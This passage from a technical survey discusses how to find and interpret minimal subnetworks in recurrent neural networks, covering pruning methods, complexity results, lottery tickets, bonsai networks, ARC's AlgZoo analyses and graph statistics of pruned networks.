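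Hadad and colleagues also give a test that is monotonic by design. A circuit passes if it matches the full network throughout a region of inputs, whatever values the removed parts take within a suitably wide range. Putting one of those parts back therefore cannot break a circuit that passes. When they took digit-recognition circuits found with the removed neurons fixed at zero and let those neurons vary, only 58% stayed faithful. Certifying a circuit against such variation took about 12 minutes, compared with a tenth of a second for the ordinary search. These were small feedforward networks, and in a recurrent network the removed units could take different values at every time step.

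### How hard is it to find the minimum?

Another way to find the minimum is to look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal makes the network fail. If sufficiency is monotonic, every sufficient subnetwork contains at least one member of each blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set of parts containing a member of every blocking set is the minimum subnetwork. The storage network's smallest blocking sets are {S}, {A, C} and {A, D}. No single unit belongs to all three, but {S, A} has a member in each, so it is the minimum.

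A partial list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three parts, and in some runs the circuit found by greedy deletion matched the bound, so it was as small as possible. The search soon requires a lot of computation, since 512 units form about 22 million groups of three.

No known method is fast in every case, and for most versions of the problem there is strong reason to think that none exists. The main results cover different kinds of network:

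| What the search must find | Networks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit within a size limit, for one input | Multilayer perceptrons | NP-complete |
| The same, for all possible inputs | Multilayer perceptrons | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A circuit within a size limit that contains no smaller sufficient circuit, for one input | Multilayer perceptrons | NP-complete |
| The same, without a size limit | Multilayer perceptrons | Open in 2025 |
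| A quasi-minimal circuit, for one input | Multilayer perceptrons | Polynomial time |
| A circuit that fails if any single part is removed | Any network with a pass-or-fail test | At most about n² tests for n parts |
| Any equivalent network with at most a given number of hidden units, for all input strings | One-layer recurrent networks with rational weights, rectified units and softmax outputs | Undecidable |

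The first five rows come from Adolfi and colleagues. Multilayer perceptrons are plain feedforward networks, and the parts to remove are their neurons. For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed answer is quick, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Requiring a circuit to work on all possible inputs makes the problem harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. The problem is also hard for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

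The fourth and sixth rows are consistent because they use different definitions of minimal. Greedy deletion quickly finds a circuit that fails after any single removal, while Adolfi and colleagues also require that the circuit contain no smaller sufficient circuit. In the exclusive-or example, removing any one of the five remaining components breaks the circuit, but a smaller sufficient circuit still exists within them.

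The last row gives the only theorem here specifically about recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) starts from a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. Its output probabilities stay at one half unless the program halts. A network with no hidden units can reproduce this output only if the program never halts, so a general method for minimising hidden units would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem covers any equivalent network and strings of any length, so it doesn't apply to a search through the subnetworks of one network, tested on a fixed set of sequences, which always finishes eventually.

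Adolfi and colleagues' theorems are about feedforward networks, but a recurrent network whose connections form no loops can reproduce a feedforward one over a few time steps. The worst case should therefore be no easier for recurrent networks. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

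### Removing units instead of connections

Removing one unit from a fully connected network of 512 units also removes its 1,022 connections. A greedy pass that tests each unit needs 512 tests, instead of 261,632 to test each connection. Mahdavi and colleagues remove whole neurons in their search in the simulated fly nerve cord, as do Yadav and Stender (2025) in *Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks*.

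Yadav and Stender worked with reservoir computers, recurrent networks whose internal weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the weights from the units to the output. Their main networks had 50 units and 5% of the possible connections. A random half of the units received the input, and a random half fed the output.

In each round, the search picks a quarter of the remaining units at random. It temporarily removes each one in turn, retrains the output weights and measures the error on test data, then permanently removes the unit whose absence gave the lowest error. It stops when five rounds in a row bring no improvement or when only 15 units remain, and returns the network with the lowest error.

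Yadav and Stender ran this search 50 times on each of five tasks. Two tasks turned a sine wave into another waveform, and the other three required remembering the input from 5, 10 or 15 steps earlier. The best networks had about 40 units or fewer on average. The smallest had 20 units and did better on the 10-step memory task than the 50-unit network it came from. Yadav and Stender also started from networks of 75 and 100 units.

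These sizes are not estimates of the smallest sufficient network, because the search returns the network with the lowest error. A smaller network that matched the original might have appeared later in the same run. Choosing which units to remove by their effect on the test data also makes the improvement look larger than it would on new data. Some of the removed units contributed little even before pruning. Yadav and Stender report that most of the removed units were disconnected or at dead ends, and in a random network this sparse, about four of the 50 units send no connection to any other.

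They suggest that testing every unit in each round, instead of a quarter of them, would give the optimal result of greedy selection. This would find the best single removal each time, but a series of such removals can still miss the smallest network, as it can in the storage network.

Removing whole units can also hide structure that removing individual connections would show. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, point out that two computations can share a unit while using different weights into and out of it, so they searched over individual weights.

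### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Csordás and colleagues first trained a network and froze its weights. They then gave each weight a number l_i and kept the weight with probability σ(l_i), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. The probabilities started at 0.9. At each training step, they drew random masks of ones and zeros, ran the masked network and adjusted the numbers to reduce

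task loss + α Σ l_i

The constant α sets the penalty for keeping weights. A tiny change in l_i usually leaves a binary mask unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Csordás and colleagues therefore ran the network with the binary mask but calculated the slope from a smoothed version. At the end, they kept every weight with a probability above one half. They avoided fractional masks because these would rescale the weights and could change what the network computes.

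Since all the l_i change together, this method can remove two parts that greedy deletion could not remove one at a time. But gradient descent can also settle on a poor mask, and the mask may still keep a part that could be removed on its own.

Csordás and colleagues used the masks to test whether networks divide their work into modules. In one experiment, they trained feedforward networks and LSTMs to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specified the operation. They then learned one mask using only addition examples and another using only multiplication examples. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, and the two overlapped mainly in the input and output layers. The researchers also applied the mask for one operation while the input specified the other. The feedforward network tended to perform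 the mask's operation, whereas the LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

In another experiment, the networks added two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. When Csordás and colleagues removed every weight in the mask for the first pair, the LSTM still scored 100% on the second pair but only 2% on the first. It had learned addition separately for each pair, although sharing one adder could have saved weights. A minimal subnetwork for the whole task would therefore contain two adders, and its size would depend on both the task and how training had arranged the solution.

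They also tested an LSTM on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that the network translates into moves. They first trained the LSTM on commands of every kind, then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did badly on combinations with "jump", and it had lost almost half of the weights leading to the "jump" output. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than a general rule. The penalty on keeping weights could also explain the result. If the network had both a general rule and special cases that used fewer weights, the search would tend to keep only the special cases that its examples required.

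A mask search can create a solution that the network did not learn during training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes subnetworks that perform well inside untrained, random networks. A useful control is to learn a mask for an untrained copy of the network. If that mask works as well as the original, the original mask is poor evidence of what the network learned.

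### The lottery-ticket procedure

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed a search that retrains the network as it shrinks:

1. Give a network random initial weights θ₀ and train it.
2. Remove a fraction of the remaining weights, starting with the smallest.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.
4. Train the smaller network and repeat from step 2.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task by itself. Starting from the same initial weights, this "winning ticket" must reach at least the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. The hypothesis concerns the subnetwork's initial weights as well as its mask, which specifies the weights to keep. In Frankle and Carbin's tests, the same masks did far worse with new random initial weights.

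"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested feedforward networks on images. One network, trained to recognize handwritten digits, started with 266,000 weights and lost about 20% of its remaining weights each round. With 21% of the weights left, training reached its best point 38% sooner than in the full network. With 3.6% left, after about 15 rounds, the network still performed roughly as well as the original. Removing the weights all at once also produced winning tickets, which are smaller networks that can match the full one when trained from their original starting weights, but removing them over several rounds found smaller ones.

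Repetition mattered even more in the two-layer LSTM that *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) trained to predict text. Repeated rounds of pruning removed up to 90% of the parameters with no noticeable loss in performance. With a single round, the tickets did worse than randomly chosen ones once 80% of the parameters were gone. Resetting the weights to values from early in training, instead of their initial values, helped only slightly. Hemmer and colleagues used the same cycle of pruning, resetting and retraining, but chose which weights to prune by their geometric score instead of by size.

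### Choosing among pruned networks by their dynamics

Retraining many candidates is slow, and the best pruning settings vary from network to network. In *Hyperpruning*, Zheng and Shlizerman (2025) try to identify good candidates early by comparing each candidate's dynamics with the full network's. They use Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearby states move apart or closer together. If two states start a tiny distance ε apart, their distance after T steps is about ε e^(λT), where λ is the exponent. With λ = −0.1, the gap shrinks to 37% of its starting size in ten steps. A network has one exponent for each dimension of its hidden state, and the full list is its Lyapunov spectrum.

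The search begins with a trained full network and a pool of sparse candidates that differ in how they remove and regrow connections during training. It trains each candidate for a few epochs (passes through the training data), computes its spectrum and reduces the spectrum to a point on a plane. It then discards the half of the pool farthest from the full network's point and adds new candidates similar to the ones it kept. After several rounds, it trains the remaining candidates fully and keeps the best.

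Zheng and Shlizerman removed 67% of the 66 million weights in a two-layer LSTM, and the pruned network reached a perplexity of 69.9 on a standard text benchmark. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The full network scored 72.4, and the best earlier pruning method reached 71.7. The search took about 15 hours to find a network with a perplexity of 72 on validation data, compared with about 150 hours for fully training one candidate after another.

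The advantage depended on how they measured the distance between spectra. Three of the six measures they tried gave perplexities of about 72.6 or higher, no better than choosing candidates by their early prediction error. The selected LSTM also still had about 22 million weights, far too many to read as a circuit. Networks with similar spectra can be wired differently, since the exponents measure only how fast differences between states grow or fade.

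### What does retraining change?

Retraining makes smaller networks possible, as it would in the storage network, but it weakens the link to the original. Hyperpruning weakens it further, because its candidates are sparse from the start of training and are never parts of the trained full network. Yadav and Stender don't change the recurrent weights, but they refit the output weights after each removal, so a unit may look dispensable only because the new output weights make up for its loss.

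Retraining a pruned network can lead back to nearly the same solution. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) compared winning tickets with the pruned, trained networks that had supplied their masks. The tickets' initial weights lay in the same basin as those earlier solutions. A basin here is a region of weights from which training leads to the same solution, whereas the basins in the earlier discussion of attractors were regions of hidden states. After training, the tickets computed very similar functions to the earlier networks.

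This evidence suggests that a winning ticket largely relearns an existing solution. But that solution had already been pruned, so the comparison does not show how closely the ticket resembles the full network. Similar outputs can also come from different mechanisms, as they do with {S, A} and {S, C, D} in the storage network.

A more direct check is to run the masked network with its original trained weights. If it passes, the trained network contained a sufficient subnetwork with exactly those connections. We cannot conclude this if the masked network passes only after retraining.

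## Reading an algorithm from the remaining weights

A mask that passes the test is only a list of connections. To get an algorithm from it, researchers have to work out what each unit's activity represents, write down the rule that updates it, and check that the rule predicts what the network does. This can work completely for networks of two units, but it has stalled on one network of 16 units, even though researchers know the exact value of every weight.

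### Finite-state machines from pruned networks

The earliest work used tasks for which researchers already knew a correct algorithm. A regular grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings of symbols are allowed, and a finite-state machine can check any string against it. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each symbol moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

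Giles and Omlin (1994), in *Pruning recurrent neural networks for improved generalization performance*, trained fully recurrent networks on strings allowed and forbidden by two grammars. One was a random grammar with ten states, and the other, triple parity, had eight states, one for each combination of three even-or-odd counts. They then pruned the networks and retrained what was left. The pruned networks classified new strings significantly better, and the rules that Giles and Omlin extracted from them were closer to the real grammar.

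A common way to extract rules from a recurrent network is to divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat each region as one state of a machine, and record which region each symbol leads to. Pruning plausibly helps because a network with fewer parts has fewer ways for its hidden state to drift between regions.

Giles and Omlin also compared pruning with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly during training, and found that pruning could do more to improve performance on new strings. A conference version by Omlin and Giles (1994), under the same title, included a larger machine with 64 states. In its tests, pruning generally did better than weight decay and didn't require guessing a decay rate. The advantage may have depended on the starting weights. According to a later account in *Improved Generalization in Recurrent Neural Networks Using the Tangent Plane Algorithm*,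 pruning beat weight decay when those weights were already close to a solution.

Castellano, Fanelli and Pelillo knew of only one earlier attempt to prune trained recurrent networks, by Giles and Omlin, when they published *Iterative pruning in second-order recurrent neural networks* in 1995. In a second-order network, each input symbol has its own table of weights between units, so the topology is one graph per symbol. Castellano and colleagues removed one unit at a time and adjusted the other weights to keep each remaining unit's total input about the same. Their test language allowed only strings without a 0. Networks that started with three or five hidden units never learned the 16 training strings, but networks that started with 12 could be cut to four and still classify every test string correctly. Even four units is more than the language requires, since the network has to remember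 only whether a 0 has appeared.

An extracted machine describes what a network computes, but not which connections compute it. If we look at the storage network three steps after each pulse, we extract the same machine, with one state for "on" and one for "off", whether we have pruned the network to {S, A} or to {S, C, D}. We have to read the weights to tell the two mechanisms apart.

### Bonsai networks

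Bonsai networks are recurrent networks that a programmer trained on small logic problems and pruned until the remaining graph looked like an electronic circuit. Their inputs and outputs use 1 for true and −1 for false. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies an activation function.

Three components are unusual. The activation function lets a single unit compute logical operations that would normally take several units. The network's starting state is trained along with its weights, so it needs no extra mechanism to detect the first step. The training penalty is based on the number of nonzero weights rather than their size. With the default settings, a weight of 1.5 adds almost the same penalty as a weight of 0.2, while a weight well below 0.1 adds almost none. A very small ordinary penalty on size then pushes the unneeded weights the rest of the way to zero.

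The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on freshly generated examples, and continue long after it has stopped making mistakes.
2. Set all weights below some threshold to zero, using the highest threshold at which the network still passes tens of thousands of random tests.
3. Do the same for the biases, then round the remaining numbers as coarsely as the tests allow.
4. Trace the graph backwards from the outputs and delete every unit that has no path to them.

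The long training in step 1 was essential. Networks usually reached perfect accuracy within 15 minutes, but their graphs were still too tangled to follow. The programmer then left one run going for several hours. The penalty stayed level for thousands of batches and then suddenly dropped, while the error remained close to zero. Most of the finished networks had lost more than 90% of their weights.

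Step 2 is magnitude pruning, which did little better than chance in Hemmer and colleagues' experiments. Pruning by magnitude is easier here because the penalty has already separated the weights into those near zero and those the network uses.

One of these networks learned to output −1, −1, 1 over and over, with no input. The programmer expected a ring of three units passing a signal around. Pruning left only two state units, which we can call P and Q. The weights into P make it true when P and Q were equal at the previous step, an operation known as XNOR. The weights into Q make it the opposite of the previous P. The output is the current value of Q. Starting from P true and Q false, the rule gives:

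| Step | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | −1 |
| 2 | false | false | −1 |
| 3 | true | true | 1 |
| 4 | true | false | −1 |

Step 4 repeats step 1, so the cycle continues indefinitely. The rule is a complete algorithm, so it also covers the fourth combination of the two units, P false and Q true, which the cycle never visits. The rule sends that combination back to itself, so a network that started there would output 1 forever. We would not discover this by testing the network from its usual starting state. In the terms used earlier, the rule has two attractors, a cycle of three states and a fixed point.

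We can follow every arrow in a graph this small, so we don't need summary measures such as path lengths. The larger bonsai networks were harder to read. One that learned to check whether brackets balance kept a running count of the nesting depth, adding or subtracting 0.04 for each bracket. It also had a unit that flipped between slightly positive and slightly negative at every step, and the programmer was not sure why the network needed it.

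Another network had to apply one of four logic gates to two inputs and switch to the next gate whenever it received a signal on a third input. Part of its graph was clearly a counter. One unit cycled through low, zero, high and zero, and another through high, high, low and low, so each gate had its own combination of values. The rest of the graph combined these signals with the two inputs through long chains of logic, including two units with six inputs each. The programmer did not work out how that part produced the right answers. An attempt to train a network to imitate a tiny computer processor failed altogether.

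### Did the special components make the networks easier to read?

One reader thought the activation function was almost cheating, and would rather have seen a network discover useful structures for itself. The XNOR unit shows why this objection is serious. An ordinary unit switches on when its total input passes a threshold. If it has two inputs of 1 or −1, with weights a and c and a bias b, the total is b + a + c or b − a − c when the inputs match, and b + a − c or b − a + c when they differ. XNOR must be on in the first two cases and off in the other two. But each pair of totals adds up to 2b, so no choice of weights can put both of the first pair above the threshold and both of the second pair below it. In a network of ordinary units, the arrow-by-arrow graph would therefore need more nodes to do what P does alone.

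The simplicity of a bonsai graph therefore comes partly from its nodes. This matters little for the three-step cycle, since an ordinary ring of three units would be just as easy to understand. For the four-gate network, we don't know how large or tangled an ordinary version would be. The sparsity also comes partly from the penalty, which shaped the solution during training, as similar methods do in some language models. Bonsai networks are good evidence that a recurrent network can be made readable, but much weaker evidence that we could prune a conventionally trained network and find something equally clear.

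### A pair of units that tracks the maximum

*AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tests whether algorithms can be read from the weights of more conventional networks. It is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC did not prune them, but some are partly sparse anyway.

The most important network here has 16 units. It reads ten numbers, one per step, then scores each of the ten positions. The highest score should mark the position of the second-largest number, and it does for 95.3% of sequences of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network has 432 weights (16 input weights, 256 between units and 160 output weights) and no biases. Its activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

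ARC began by rescaling the units, which makes the weights easier to compare without changing what the network computes. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights, leaving any connection from the unit to itself unchanged, its activity doubles but its effect on the rest of the network stays the same. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have very different weights, so magnitude scores can be misleading.

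After rescaling, five of the units have a simple pattern of incoming weights. These are rounded values, and the weights from all other units are close to zero:

| To ↓ / from → | Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

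Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen, so we can study them as a separate network. Let m be the sum of their activities before a new input x arrives. The first two rows of the table then say:

new unit 2 = ReLU(m) = m

new unit 4 = ReLU(x − m)

Activities are never negative, so m isn't either, and ReLU has no effect in the first line. The new sum is m + ReLU(x − m), which equals the larger of m and x. The pair therefore always adds up to the largest input so far (or zero, if every input has been negative). Unit 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

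We can check this on the inputs 0.5, 2 and 1, starting with both units at zero:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Units 6 and 7 use this pair. Unit 7 computes ReLU(m − x), which is how far the latest input falls below the maximum. Unit 6 does the same but receives only unit 2's output, which is a step behind. It therefore compares the latest input with a maximum that leaves out the input just before it.

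On the same three inputs, unit 7 ends at 2 − 1 = 1 and unit 6 ends at ReLU(0.5 − 1) = 0. Because unit 7 is positive, some earlier input was larger than the final 1. Because unit 6 is zero, no earlier input except the 2 was larger than 1. The last input must therefore be the second largest, which is the right answer.

Unit 1 goes back one step further. If a fourth input of 0.7 arrives, unit 1 adds the earlier activities of units 2, 4 and 6, subtracts unit 7's activity and the new input, and gets 2 + 0 + 0 − 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This is how far 0.7 falls below the second largest of the four inputs, which is 1.

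The general idea is to compute the maximum with one input left out, since the maximum of a list without its largest number is the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

### Where the reading stops

The five units in the table are the easy ones to interpret. Most of the other eleven have many substantial connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. The hand-built network also needs 22 hidden units, while the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least some of the computation differently.

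Rounding is also a problem. Treating a near-zero weight as zero in effect prunes it in the analysis, and the small errors this introduces can accumulate in a recurrent network. For instance, if the pair kept only 98% of its sum at each step, an early maximum would shrink to 83% of its value after nine steps. ARC did not account for these errors, which matter more for the more complicated units.

Pruning units from the trained network may not make it easier to understand. In an online discussion, a reader named Keane informally reported that almost every removal hurt accuracy badly. If this result holds, nearly all the units are necessary in the sense defined earlier, and greedy deletion would stop almost immediately, leaving a network that is close to minimal but still unreadable. The 22-unit network is larger than the trained one, but it is more accurate and much easier to understand, so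 searching for the smallest network can mean missing the clearest one.

Removing individual connections might still simplify the graph, since many weights into the five readable units are already close to zero. It would help less with the units whose weights are mostly large.

Keane made more progress by looking at the hidden state as a whole. It follows a spiral over time, and its angle encodes a position in the sequence, which the output weights convert into scores. A shift about a quarter the size encodes whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. On this account, much of the readout depends on two or three directions in the space of hidden states, each involving many units, so a graph with one node per unit would not show them.

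Another reader described units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained about 99% of the variation in their activities. But it was fitted to recorded activity, so it describes what the units do and still has to be derived from the weights. When Keane presented the spiral account, Hilton, a researcher at ARC, asked for such a derivation and for an estimate of the network's accuracy based on it.

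### ARC's standard for a full explanation

Hilton's request reflects ARC's unusual definition of explaining why a network performs well, which is to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its structure rather than from a sample of test runs. Without looking at any weights, we could make a crude estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. A good explanation has to get much closer to 95.3%.

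ARC judges these estimates in two ways, the more practical of which is to compare them with random sampling. Running the 16-unit network on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate from the weights is competitive if its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. To rule out a lucky guess, ARC adds noise to the weights and checks the estimate on many altered copies of the network.

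The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking something that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit of surprise if it holds, and a one-in-2,048 chance adds 11 bits. We add up the surprise from every check in the explanation, plus any that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights.

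The smallest network in the second-largest family shows how to read an algorithm from the weights. It has two units and ten parameters. It reads only two numbers, and the second-largest of them is the smaller one, so that is the one it has to find. ARC gives an idealized version that we can follow by hand. The input reaches one unit, Y, with weight 1 and the other, Z, with weight −1. Each unit inhibits itself with weight −1 and excites the other with weight 1.

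After the first number, x₀, only one of the units can be active, and Y − Z equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative. After the second number, x₁, Y becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and Z becomes ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is Y − Z = x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is x₀ − x₁. The first position therefore has the higher score exactly when x₀ is the smaller number, so the network is always right.

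The trained version's weights have the same signs but less tidy values. The difference between its two scores is a weighted difference between x₀ and x₁, with coefficients that vary across six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer is reliable only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly the same. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

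The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of ten weights and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 adds 14 bits, comparing the weightings in four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training did, since training probably had to tune those near-equalities. This match is the least certain part of the argument, because nobody has counted the bits of optimisation directly and the storage size of the weights gives only an upper limit.

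Checking regions one by one quickly becomes impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the next network, with four units and three inputs, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

| Parameters | Units | Numbers read | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy | Estimate from the weights | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
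| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much cheaper than sampling | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly matches sampling | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units | None good enough | No |

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, made outperforming random sampling ARC's main goal because they want to prevent catastrophic behaviour in AI systems. A failure that occurs once in a billion runs will probably not appear in a test of a million runs. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to use the algorithm a network has learned to estimate how often such failures would happen, even if no test has produced one.

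The standard is useful to someone reading a pruned graph mainly because it exposes gaps in an explanation. The account of units 2 and 4 is convincing and easy to check, but it doesn't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 70% or 99%. The algorithm for the bonsai cycle easily meets the standard because it predicts every output, while the one for the four-gate network fails because half of it is missing.

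But the standard does not measure how well a person understands a network. A program could produce an excellent estimate through millions of calculations that nobody could follow. ARC accepts this and says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps shouldn't be called interpretability. Someone who wants to know how a network stores a memory may reasonably do without a prediction of the network's accuracy, as long as they test their account another way.

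### Progress since January 2026

ARC's challenge is to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. About six months after the release, Hilton knew of no work specifically on these networks beyond the readers' comments. He called the progress in those comments "fairly marginal" and thought the challenge was not much closer to being met.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a feedforward network with random weights without running it. For wide networks, the estimates were more accurate than sampling. ARC then opened a contest to improve the method on networks with eight hidden layers (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The next round raised this to 32 because ARC's existing algorithms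 work poorly on deep networks. That weakness matters for recurrent networks, since running one for ten steps is like passing activity through ten layers with the same weights. Hilton also expects trained networks to be much harder than random ones.

Language models can now read some algorithms from weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network that plays the video game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written its weights directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into ordinary code. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

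The models also translated networks that played badly, and the translations reproduced the networks' mistakes. Translations based only on how a sensible Breakout player behaves would have played better than the networks did.

Astra had less success with trained networks. Goworek and colleagues invented three new games and trained networks to play them. From the weights, Astra identified where objects were on the board, which a simple heatmap of the input weights also shows. It mostly missed how the games worked, including what each action did.

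*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports a similar divide on a larger benchmark of 1,461 problems, which involved building, changing or analysing small networks, some of them recurrent. Astra solved 83% of them, including all 448 in which the weights and the task description fully determined the answer. Of the 243 problems it failed, 241 involved trained weights. But 228 of the 243 also depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra never saw, so missing data may explain many of the failures better than unreadable weights do.

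The Breakout comparison has a similar complication, because the network that the models translated was both sparse and deliberately designed, with each unit given a specific job before its weights were set. The trained networks were neither sparse nor designed this way. Pruning a trained Breakout network to about 800 weights and asking the same models to translate it would help show whether sparsity alone is enough for translation.

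## Hubs, path lengths and clustering in pruned networks

We could follow every arrow in the two-unit bonsai network, but not in a graph with 50 units and 190 arrows. Researchers describe graphs of that size with statistics, such as how evenly the arrows are spread among the units and how many steps separate one unit from another. These statistics can reveal a pattern that many pruned networks share, but it is much harder to work out from them how any one network computes.

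### Three measures, worked by hand

Take four units with five arrows between them: 1→2, 2→3, 3→1, 3→4 and 4→1.

A unit's in-degree is the number of arrows it receives, and its out-degree is the number it sends. The degree distribution P(k) is the fraction of units with degree k. Unit 1 has an in-degree of 2 and the other three units have an in-degree of 1, so the in-degree distribution is P(1) = 3/4 and P(2) = 1/4. A hub is a unit whose degree is far above the average.

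The average path length L is the mean number of arrows on the shortest route from one unit to another, over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

L = Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1))

| From ↓ / to → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |

The twelve distances add up to 21, so L = 21/12 = 1.75. The formula fails if some unit cannot reach another, as in the storage network, where no route leads from S to A.

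The clustering coefficient measures how often a unit's neighbours are also connected to each other. For unit i it is

C_i = t_i / (k_i(k_i − 1) − 2b_i)

where t_i is the number of triangles that include unit i, k_i is its in-degree plus its out-degree, and b_i is the number of neighbours with which it exchanges arrows in both directions. The bottom line is the largest number of triangles the unit could have, given that an arrow between two neighbours can run either way. Unit 1 has three arrows, so it could have 3 × 2 = 6 triangles. It has two, which 2→3 and 3→4 complete, so C₁ = 1/3. Unit 3 also scores 1/3, and units 2 and 4 score 1/2. The average for the graph is 5/12, or about 0.42.

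### Random graphs for comparison

We can't tell whether 0.42 is high without a null model, a graph of the same size and density whose links follow some simple rule. Three such rules are standard:

- An Erdős–Rényi graph links pairs of nodes chosen at random.
- A Watts–Strogatz graph starts as a ring in which each node has links to its nearest neighbours. Each link then has a probability p of being moved to a random node.
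- A Barabási–Albert graph grows one node at a time. New nodes link to existing ones with a probability proportional to the number of links those already have, so a few early nodes become hubs.

*Photonic reservoir computing with complex networks* (Park, Watabe and colleagues, 2026) measured the last two kinds in graphs of 1,024 nodes with about eight links per node. The first two rows below are estimates from standard formulas for graphs of the same size and density.

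| Graph | Clustering | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Ring before any rewiring | 0.64 | 64 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 0.008 | About 3.5 |
| Watts–Strogatz, p = 0.1 | 0.47 | 5.00 |
| Barabási–Albert | 0.04 | 3.16 |

Moving a tenth of the ring's links cuts the average path from 64 steps to 5 but leaves most of the triangles in place. Graphs with short paths and high clustering are called small-world. The Barabási–Albert graph has little clustering but even shorter paths, because most routes can pass through a hub. Its degrees roughly follow a power law, P(k) ∝ k^−γ, and such graphs are called scale-free.

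Hemmer and colleagues combine path length and clustering into a small-world index:

index = (L − L_ring) / (L_random − L_ring) × (C − C_random) / (C_ring − C_random)

It runs from 0 to 1. With the values in the table, the Watts–Strogatz graph scores about 0.7 and the Barabási–Albert graph about 0.05.

### What geometric pruning leaves

Hemmer and colleagues applied these measures to their 50-unit networks after geometric pruning had removed 92.4% of the weights, which left each unit with an average of about four incoming and four outgoing connections. The pruned graphs combined features of two of the standard types. Like small-world graphs, they were more clustered than random graphs of the same density without having longer paths, and they also had a few hubs.

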